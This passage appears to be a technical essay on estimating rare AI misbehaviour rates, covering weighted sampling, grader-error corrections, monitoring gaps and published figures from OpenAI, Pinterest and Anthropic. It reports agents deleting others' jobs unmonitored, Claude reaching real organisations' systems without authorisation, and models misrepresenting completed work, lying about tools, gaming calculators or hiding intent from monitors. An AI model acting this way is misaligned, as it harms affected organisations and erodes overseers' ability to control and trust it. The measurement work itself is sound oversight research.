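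In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted, before they looked at the results, that no new type of misbehaviour would appear in ChatGPT traffic at or above their detection threshold of about 0.003%. The rule of three gives the same upper bound when 100,000 conversations contain no cases.

The rule assumes that the grader would have recognised a case. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

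If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of a million has a 90% chance of containing none. The developer would need to grade 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and a billion to estimate the rate to within about 10%.

At 100 million conversations a week, this failure still happens about ten times a week. If each case could help someone build a weapon, the developer needs to find the cases more than it needs a precise rate. Suppose a classifier scans everything, detects 80% of the cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It produces about 100,000 flags a week, of which eight are real. A careful grader can read all the flagged conversations for about $1,000.

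The search doesn't show how many cases the classifier missed. To estimate that number, the developer also has to grade a random sample of the unflagged conversations. Even if all the conversations in a sample of 100,000 are clean, the rule of three still allows for up to 3,000 missed cases among the 100 million. A search this thorough can therefore find dangerous failures without establishing that few remain.

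### Sampling risky conversations more often

A developer can find more cases with the same grading budget by sampling risky conversations more often, but raw counts then become misleading. At the rates in Anthropic's internal monitoring, a case from traffic sampled at 25% represents four cases, and a case from traffic sampled at 0.2% represents 500. Ten cases from the first and two from the second would therefore represent about 40 and 1,000. The developer can't scale up a case properly without knowing its chance of selection, and ai.rud.is describes the 0.02% coverage as inconsistent.

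The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published in 1943, makes this correction when items can have different chances of selection. Suppose a developer has 1,000 conversations and can grade only 20. A classifier has rated 100 as high risk and 900 as low risk.

1. The developer gives each high-risk conversation a weight of 9 and each low-risk one a weight of 1. The weights add up to 1,800.
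2. Dividing each weight by the total gives the chance of selection on any one draw: 1 in 200 for a high-risk conversation and 1 in 1,800 for a low-risk one.
3. The developer draws 20 times, returning each conversation to the pool afterwards. On average, half the draws are high risk. Assume that exactly ten are.
4. A careful grader finds violations in four of the ten high-risk draws and in none of the low-risk ones.
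5. The developer divides each violation by its chance of selection, which turns it into 200, and averages over all 20 draws.

In symbols, with $m$ draws, $y_i$ equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ the chance of selecting that conversation, the estimated number of violations is

$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{y_i}{p_i} = \frac{4 \times 200}{20} = 40$$

The estimated prevalence is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. Without the correction, four violations in 20 draws would have given an estimate of 20%. The correction removes the bias because a high-risk conversation is nine times as likely to enter the sample but counts a ninth as much when it does. The classifier's score affects which conversations the grader reads, but the grader decides whether each one is a violation.

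The drawback is that one unexpected violation in the low-risk group has a large effect on the estimate. If one of the ten low-risk draws had also been a violation, it would have added 1,800/10, or 180, to the estimated total and raised the estimated rate from 4% to 13%.

Statisticians often summarise this cost as an effective sample size. With $a_i = 1/p_i$, the usual formula, from the statistician Leslie Kish, gives

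$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum a_i\right)^2}{\sum a_i^2} = \frac{(10 \times 200 + 10 \times 1{,}800)^2}{10 \times 200^2 + 10 \times 1{,}800^2} \approx 12$$

If the risk score is useless, the 20 draws with unequal probabilities are about as precise as 12 with equal probabilities. For example, if 4% of the conversations in each group contain violations, the weighted sample has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, against 4.4 for a simple random sample of 20. But if all 40 violations are in the high-risk group, the weighted sample's standard error falls to 1.8 points. The effective sample size doesn't show this gain because it depends only on how uneven the weights are.

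### Pinterest's version

Pinterest's items also differ in how many people see them. Its measure is the share of views that went to violating content, so an image with a million views counts a million times as much as an image with one. Dobi and colleagues give item $j$ the weight

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views and $s_j$ is the risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every item's chance of selection above zero, and an item without a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median. After grading, Pinterest divides the estimated views of violating items by the estimated views of all items:

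$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i C_i\,y_i/p_i}{\sum_i C_i/p_i}$$

For a developer that counts every conversation once, $C_i$ is 1 throughout.

Over a year of daily use in three policy areas, samples chosen using risk scores had 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times the share of violations found in samples chosen by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so Dobi and colleagues also tested the method on 300,000 simulated items, of which about 0.5% were violations.

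With 10,000 draws, using the risk score at its normal strength raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, even though the effective sample size fell to 43% of the draws. Setting $\gamma$ to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. Setting $\gamma$ to 4 raised the share of violations to a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at the normal setting because a few items with tiny chances of selection and huge weights dominated the estimate.

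When the researchers made the simulated risk score less accurate, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval widened by up to 63%. An outdated classifier therefore makes this kind of estimate less precise without biasing it. Strong weighting is still risky for AI developers, because a classifier will probably give a low score to a kind of violation that wasn't in its training data, and conversations containing that violation would rarely be sampled.

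A developer can also use one sample to answer several questions. Pinterest stores each sampled item's views by country, age of content and part of the app, so it can estimate a separate rate for each without drawing another sample. A chatbot developer could do the same for languages or products, but the precision of each estimate would depend on the number of cases in that group.

Weighting by groups does not require individual risk scores. Anthropic sampled episodes of Claude's training from families of computer and website tasks, looking for reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused on the grounds that the website was simulated. It then weighted the results by the number of episodes in the related families and estimated a rate of 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training and 0.14% late.

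### Sentinel clinics and early symptoms

Health departments sometimes use sentinel surveillance, collecting detailed data from a few chosen sites instead of a representative sample. For example, they may use clinics that test patients with flu symptoms every week. Steady reporting from the same clinics can show that flu season has started or that a new strain has arrived, even if their patients differ from the rest of the population.

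A developer could choose a few sites, each a product, language or consenting business customer, and grade all of their conversations every week. If violations rose at one site after an update, the developer would have all of that site's graded conversations from before and after to compare. It couldn't treat the sites' combined rate as the rate for the whole service, because it chose them by judgement and so has no known selection probabilities to use in correcting the rate.

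Syndromic surveillance counts early signs of illness instead of confirmed diagnoses. Officials might follow emergency visits for fever and cough, or sales of diarrhoea medicine, to spot an outbreak before laboratory results arrive. Each sign can have a harmless cause, so officials investigate a rise before calling it an outbreak.

OpenAI has tried something similar, treating users' reactions as the symptoms. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. The judges then assessed whether ChatGPT had caused the change, and grouped similar failures together. In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT's code deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and complained about the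 lost data.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models. This makes them a good place to look, but most violations could still be elsewhere. If the mood worsened in one conversation in ten, and violations were twice as common in those as in the rest, those conversations would contain only about 18% of all violations.

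Like users' own reports, this method is likely to miss violations that please the user. In one example, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges noticed the conversation only because the message mentioned distress, and Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch".

Officials use syndromic data mainly for speed, whereas OpenAI's judges worked through old conversations. The main benefit of the judges' search was that it revealed failures nobody had specified in advance, such as ChatGPT promising to work in the background when it couldn't. Once a developer knows about such a failure, it can write a case definition and measure its rate in a random sample.

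### A huge log can still leave cases out

Every method so far works only on conversations in the sampling frame, the set from which a sample can be drawn. If the frame covers a share $q$ of the traffic, the overall rate is

$$r = q\,r_{\text{in}} + (1-q)\,r_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose the sampling frame covers 60% of conversations and has 10 violations per 100,000, while the remaining conversations have 40 per 100,000. The overall rate is 22 per 100,000, but a sample from the frame will give about 10, however large the sample is.

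Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, enough to measure fairly rare events. They excluded traffic from OpenAI's API, its Enterprise product and its coding agent Codex, along with Temporary Chats and conversations from employees and from users who had not allowed this use of their data. They also excluded conversations with attached files, because their software couldn't process them. They say their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. A failure that occurs mainly when ChatGPT reads a long document could therefore be common but almost absent from their data.

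Some events are never logged. ai.rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The company did not log this employee's AI use. The agent started more agents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff learned of it from the deletion itself. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

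Other conversations are stored but never scanned. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one case, citing Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from contractors who gave feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges during that period. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the recording of flags.

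The classifiers examined none of these 133 million exchanges, so a count of flags would have been zero. If they had examined every exchange, been able to recognise every case and still flagged none, the rule of three would put the rate below about 2.3 per 100 million. Because they examined none, $n$ was zero and the rule gives no upper bound. A developer should therefore record how many conversations a classifier scored as well as how many it flagged.

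Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could scan them later with a newer model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke violations. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Treating every flag as possible contractor misuse would have produced about 19 times as many cases. The Next Web also reports that staff read 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the deliberate exercises. To estimate how many cases the newer model missed, staff would need to read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

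Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search for tests in which Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. The counting problem is the same as for production traffic. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April 2026. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and identified all three the next day, so most of the delay in finding them came from not looking at stored transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

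The 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. An AI agent had helped to search for them, but missed a set of transcripts from other runs with access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while gathering transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, among the missed transcripts. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

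Searching a wider set of transcripts makes the search more complete but can make the rate meaningless. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 4 per 100,000. Seven runs, the total after the fourth incident, out of 481 million transcripts is about 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower. The rate fell because the larger set included many other kinds of test, training data and logs from agents' helpers, not because Claude's behaviour had improved. The denominator no longer approximated the number of opportunities for this failure.

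A random sample would probably have missed the incidents in the larger set, which had seven affected runs among 481 million transcripts. A 1% sample, or almost five million transcripts, would have had a 93% chance of missing all seven.

Developers can look for gaps in the sampling frame by comparing totals from separate systems. If billing records show 100 million conversations in a week and the classifier's log shows 93 million, seven million went unscanned, and staff can check which products they came from. Developers can also plant test conversations with known violations in each product and check whether reviewers receive a flag. A violation planted in the contractors' traffic could have exposed the gap in May 2025, because it would have produced no flag.

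## How do the grader's mistakes change the measured rate?

A grader that makes few mistakes can still report nearly twice the true violation rate. It misses some violations, which lowers the measured rate, and wrongly flags some clean conversations, which raises it. When violations are rare, the wrong flags usually raise the rate more than the misses lower it. A developer can correct the rate if it knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. People have to check a sample of the grader's work to find this out, and if the sample is small, the corrected rate is very uncertain.

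### From the true rate to the measured rate

If $\theta$ is the true rate, $s$ the grader's sensitivity and $f$ its false positive rate, the measured rate is

$$M = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

The first term is the violations that the grader catches, and the second is the clean conversations that it wrongly flags.

Suppose again that 1,000 of a million conversations contain violations, a true rate of 0.1%. A grader with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 900 of them, along with 999 of the 999,000 clean conversations. The measured rate is about 0.19%, and only 47% of the flagged conversations contain violations. The 999 false positives distort the measured rate more than the 100 missed violations do.

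| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Measured rate when the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.19% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.29% |
| 90% | 1% | 1.09% |

False flags can raise the measured rate to many times the true rate, while missed cases can lower it by at most the true rate. False flags also make improvement harder to see. If the true rate halved to 0.05%, the first grader's measured rate would fall by only 24%, to 0.145%, because the number of false flags would barely change.

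OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. False positives alone could produce a rate this low, since a grader that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would produce it even if no message showed such signs. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives, but it gives neither the grader's sensitivity nor its false positive rate, so readers can't correct the figure.

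For more common events, the two kinds of mistake can cancel out. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested Zephyr, an open language model, on tweets of which 43.0% were hateful. Zephyr also labelled 43.0% as hateful, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. An accurate total therefore doesn't show that a grader is accurate, and the total would be inaccurate if the share of hateful tweets changed.

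### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{M-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, the correction gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%, which is the true rate. It subtracts the false flags and then scales up the rest to allow for missed cases. If $s$ and $f$ are equal, the grader flags violations and clean conversations equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate from its flags.

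Correcting for the grader's mistakes can change a result considerably. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), people reviewed 250 of 3,850 text segments that an AI model had labelled in UK police logs. Adjusting for the model's mistakes, using a related method that handles several labels, cut the share of incidents labelled "uncertain" from 17.3% to 5.7%.

The corrected rate can also be negative, which is impossible for a true rate. Suppose staff estimated the grader's false positive rate at 0.1% last month, but this month it flags only 0.08% of conversations. The formula then gives about −0.02%. The sample may have contained few flags by chance, the grader may have improved, or staff may have estimated the false positive rate on unusually difficult conversations.

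*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, and set negative results to zero. A developer that does this should still publish the upper limit, because zero is only the best estimate. It should also keep the negative values when averaging over many weeks. Otherwise the weeks with too few flags no longer fully offset those with too many, and the average is too high.

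### Why the interval widens

The grader's error rates are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty carries over into the corrected rate. Dobi and colleagues give an approximation for its standard error (SE):

$$\text{SE}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\text{SE}(M)^2 + \theta^2\,\text{SE}(s)^2 + (1-\theta)^2\,\text{SE}(f)^2}}{s-f}$$

When violations are rare, $\theta^2$ is tiny and $(1-\theta)^2$ is almost 1, so uncertainty about the false positive rate matters far more than uncertainty about sensitivity. In the example, suppose the grader has read a million conversations, and staff have estimated its error rates from 100 known violations and 10,000 known clean conversations. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.03% to 0.17%. If staff treated the error rates as exact, they would report an interval of 0.09% to 0.11%. Grading more conversations would hardly narrow the first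 interval, but estimating the false positive rate from 100,000 known clean conversations instead of 10,000 would narrow it to about 0.075% to 0.125%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for dividing the human checks between violations and clean cases. For this grader, that means checking about 53 clean conversations for every violation.

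A small check of a grader's accuracy can leave a very wide interval around the corrected rate. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined emails that AI agents wrote in a business simulation. One of its graders had a sensitivity of 57.1% and a false positive rate of 2.3%. The corrected rate was 18.7%, with a 95% interval from 6.7% to 55.7%. In an earlier pilot, two runs of the grader had agreed on the main label of all 200 emails, but a consistent grader can make the same mistakes every time.

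The people who check the grader can be wrong too. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) examines reviewers' tendency to be more likely to miss positive cases when those cases are rare. If reviewers overlook real violations among the grader's flags, they will count correct flags as false, and the corrected rate will be too low. In that study, reviewers missed fewer rare cases when they received feedback on a balanced mix of cases, and when they gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

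### Two-stage screening

In two-stage screening, a cheap grader reads every conversation and a more careful one reads only those the first flags. Suppose the first stage catches 80% of the 1,000 violations and wrongly flags 1% of the clean conversations. It passes on 10,790 conversations, 800 of them violations. If the second stage keeps 95% of those violations and 1% of the false flags, the final list has 760 violations and about 100 clean conversations. Positive predictive value rises from 7% to 88%.

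The second stage checks only flagged conversations, so the developer can't detect any of the 200 violations that the first stage missed without also checking some unflagged conversations. Here about one unflagged conversation in 5,000 contains a violation, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about two.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested this kind of screening by running both stages on the same 5,000 Claude conversations. The screening was meant to find conversations that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. The first stage, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded 78.4% of all conversations. It also discarded 11.7% of those that the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated as having moderate or severe potential for either effect. The 11.7% doesn't include cases that both models missed, because the test used the larger model's labels as the truth.

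*AICompanionBench* (2026) used AI models to screen 43,851 conversations with AI companions. The first screen flagged 8,666, and a person reviewed 2,295 of those. This is a reasonable way to collect examples for a benchmark, which was the study's purpose. But it can't show how common unsafe conversations are, because nobody read any of the 35,185 that the first screen didn't flag.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of the mental health chatbot Ash, added the missing check. The researchers, several of whom work for the company that makes Ash, had an AI judge read 20,000 conversations four times each. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had missed, and found three in which a user had raised self-harm and Ash had provided no crisis resources.

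Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the judge had labelled them. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The judge had flagged those six and five others, so its measured sensitivity was 100%. With only six cases, however, the 95% interval runs from 54% to 100%. Stamatis and colleagues calculate that if the sensitivity were 54%, there would have been about 5.5 failures among the 20,000 conversations instead of three.

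Even 5.5 may be too low. The estimate of the judge's sensitivity comes from six conversations that Ash handled properly, and the judge may also miss hints that are too subtle for Ash. The random sample avoids this problem but is much less precise. With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5%, or 100 failures in 20,000.

The random sample can also be used to correct the judge's count of conversations about suicide or self-harm. The judge flagged 482 of the 20,000 (2.4%) at the stricter threshold, which requires flags in at least three of the four readings. The Rogan–Gladen correction reduces this to about 1.6%. Given uncertainty about the false positive rate alone, the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.1%.

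### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate sensitivity and the false positive rate separately. The grader labels a large set of conversations, and people label a small random sample that the grader has also labelled. The average difference between the two sets of labels in the small sample gives the correction:

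$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{PPI}} = M_{\text{large}} - (M_{\text{small}} - H_{\text{small}})$$

$M$ is the share of conversations that the grader flags, and $H$ is the share that people label as violations. Suppose the grader flags 0.19% of a million conversations. In a random sample of 10,000 of them, it flags 19 and people label 10 as violations, so the grader's rate in the sample is 0.09 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate for the full million is 0.19% − 0.09% = 0.10%.

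A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the grader:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{PPI++}} = H_{\text{small}} + \lambda\,(M_{\text{large}} - M_{\text{small}})$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is ordinary PPI. Statisticians choose the value that gives the smallest expected error, so a poor grader gets little weight.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen when the random samples are large and the grader is imperfect. Its simulations covered true rates from 10% to 90%, far above most violation rates. Applying its formulas to the 0.1% example, with a million machine labels and 10,000 human ones, gives these approximate standard errors.

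| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.032 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.037 |
| PPI | 0.033 |
| PPI++ | 0.024 |
| People read all 1,899 flagged conversations and a random 8,101 of the rest | 0.012 |

Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI do slightly worse here than ignoring the grader, because false flags add more noise than the extra million labels remove. PPI++ improves precision as much as about 7,300 additional human labels would. The last method does better still, because people read every conversation that the grader flags. But the 8,101 sampled unflagged conversations will contain less than one missed violation on average. If they contain none, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 0.037% for the rate of missed violations among all unflagged conversations, so the interval extends further above the estimate than below it.

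### Tests with AI judges

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI answers. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using human votes for a random tenth of the comparisons and AI judgements for the rest. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27–30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76–96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. Intervals from uncorrected AI judgements were narrower, but against some models they missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

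Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen despite its wider intervals. In their Chatbot Arena test, the method's 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of random splits for each of six models. But none of the seven AI judges they assessed there was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat an estimate from the same number of human labels alone.

They argue for Rogan–Gladen because it still works when violations are more common in the human-labelled set than in production traffic. Developers often build such sets on purpose because a random sample contains few violations. Suppose half of the labelled conversations are violations. The example grader flags 45.05% of that set, 4.95 points too few, so PPI would add 4.95 points to the flagged rate in production and give about 5.1% instead of 0.1%. Rogan–Gladen avoids this error by estimating sensitivity only from the violations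 and the false positive rate only from the clean conversations.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about its own method, which uses the judge's scores instead of yes-or-no labels. The method was more precise than Rogan–Gladen when the human-labelled set matched the data. When the two differed, its estimates were off by up to 14 percentage points, while Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.7 points.

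A developer should therefore use PPI++ if it can label a random sample of production traffic, and Rogan–Gladen if it has only a set enriched with violations. The clean conversations in that set must still be typical, because if they are mostly borderline cases, the estimated false positive rate will be too high and the corrected rate too low.

### When the grader's error rates change

Both methods can fail if a developer reuses old error rates for a new model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), AI judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Rogan–Gladen with one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The shared correction made the mistake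 larger because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

The same could happen when a developer compares violation rates before and after an update. If the new model writes in a style that the grader judges less accurately, the old error rates no longer apply. The developer needs fresh human labels for the new model's conversations.

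Replacing the grader causes a similar problem. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, Dobi and colleagues compared several AI models with a single human reviewer on items that experts had labelled. Claude Opus 4.6's sensitivity was 14 points below the reviewer's, and its false positive rate was 2.7 points below. Gemini 3.1 Pro's sensitivity was 4 points above the reviewer's, and its false positive rate was 3.3 points above. Switching from Claude to Gemini would therefore raise the measured rate even if the content stayed the same. Williams and colleagues recalculated GPT-5's older test results because OpenAI's graders had changed since it first published them. A developer can recalculate its own older results if it grades some of the same conversations with both versions of the grader, as it would with a changed definition.

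Error rates can also differ by language or topic. Suppose violations are equally common in two languages, at 0.1%, but the grader's false positive rate is 0.1% in one and 0.3% in the other. The measured rates would be 0.19% and 0.39%, and speakers of the second language would appear to get violations about twice as often. The developer needs to estimate error rates separately for each language, with reviewers who can read it. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) translated conversations into English before people labelled them. This is cheaper, but if the translation loses a threat or an insult, the human label will be wrong.

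Many developers use their own models as graders, and a grader may share the blind spots of the model it judges or grade it leniently. Williams and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5 to grade GPT-5-series models. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies, they warned that their OpenAI judge might be "marking its own homework". They repeated the ranking with another OpenAI model, o3, as the judge, and only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order. This rules out a quirk of one judge, but OpenAI's models could still share a bias. In Fiedler's biology test, there was little sign of favouritism, since a Gemma judge put Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 points, nearly as far as the Mistral judge did. A developer can test for favouritism by having people label conversations from its own model and a competitor's, then comparing the grader's error rates on each.

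Some graders also depend on the model's written reasoning, as Sheahan and Carroll's did when judging concealed uncertainty. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. The grader's sensitivity and the measured rate would then both fall, which would look like an improvement. Reasoning can also mislead a grader, as it did when Claude described a real software registry as a simulation and Anthropic's monitor flagged almost nothing.

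### When Pinterest corrects its rates

Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest normally leaves its measured rates uncorrected, because the correction adds uncertainty and isn't worthwhile when false flags are few. Staff regularly send a random subset of each day's sample to human reviewers to monitor the grader's error rates. They apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between AI and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. In the 0.1% example, the false positive rate is more than half the measured rate, so Pinterest would correct it.

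Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect until staff have checked it:

1. They run the grader again on the same sampled items.
2. Experts review the flagged items that contribute most to the rise. Because of the sampling weights, a few items can account for much of it.
3. If the grader is at fault, staff re-estimate its error rates, apply the correction and revise the figures for the affected days.

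The experts usually find that false flags are borderline material, so a rise in them may mean users are seeing worse content. But Pinterest counts them as errors because the metric is supposed to follow the written policy.

Pinterest concentrates on rises because false flags push up the measured rate of a rare event. But the measured rate can also fall suddenly if a new grader or prompt misses more violations. A developer should investigate falls in the same way, because if it investigates only rises, it will correct only the errors that make its system look worse.

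## What rates have developers measured?

OpenAI has published rates for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in ChatGPT, each of which occurred in fewer than one reply in 300. Anthropic has published a large study of consumer conversations with Claude, and upper bounds on how often its agents inside the company break certain rules. Both have published much less about refusals, and their figures don't show how many refusals were unwarranted. Most of the rates come straight from AI graders and aren't corrected for the graders' mistakes.

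### Signs of distress in ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT's users showed three kinds of distress and how much better its updated model responded to them.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses in production traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
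| Acceptable responses on a deliberately hard test, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
| Fall in undesired responses relative to GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The first two rows describe users, not ChatGPT's mistakes. *Who's in Charge?* cites more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people and 0.15% about 1.2 million. Some people show more than one kind of distress, so the columns can't be added. The two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

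The third row does describe the model, but only in relative terms. OpenAI compared the update with the version of GPT-5 it had released on 15 August and gave no starting rate. A 65% fall could mean that undesired responses went from 20% of these conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. For self-harm, OpenAI had also added other safeguards, so the fall may not be due entirely to the new model.

On the hard tests, the share of unacceptable responses fell by 89%, 61% and 94% respectively. These reductions were larger than in production traffic for two areas and slightly smaller for self-harm. The clinicians' figures come from a different comparison, between the new model and the older GPT-4o, on about 1,800 responses to challenging conversations.

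### How OpenAI forecasts rates before a release

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation tries to predict how often a new model will misbehave by having it reply to real conversations from the previous model. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Researchers choose random user messages from recent production traffic. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
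3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't yet track.
4. Researchers fix the instructions for an AI grader in each category. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers applied the method to four GPT-5-series models, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The data exclude business customers, coding agents and some other traffic. Each simulation covers only one reply, so it can't show how a user would have reacted to the new model over a longer conversation.

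For GPT-5.4, the team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced the forecasts. However, OpenAI didn't have the new forecasts when it decided to release the model.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two errors in the figures they used for comparison. Both errors had made Deployment Simulation look better than it was.

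The next table gives the final results, in cases per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.2 column shows what a forecaster would have predicted by assuming no change.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
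| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
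| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

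The observed GPT-5.4 rates add up to about 1,440 per 100,000 replies. The graders flagged at most about 1.4% of replies for any of these behaviours, since some replies may fall into more than one category. The four most common categories all involve misleading the user and account for more than 70% of the total.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

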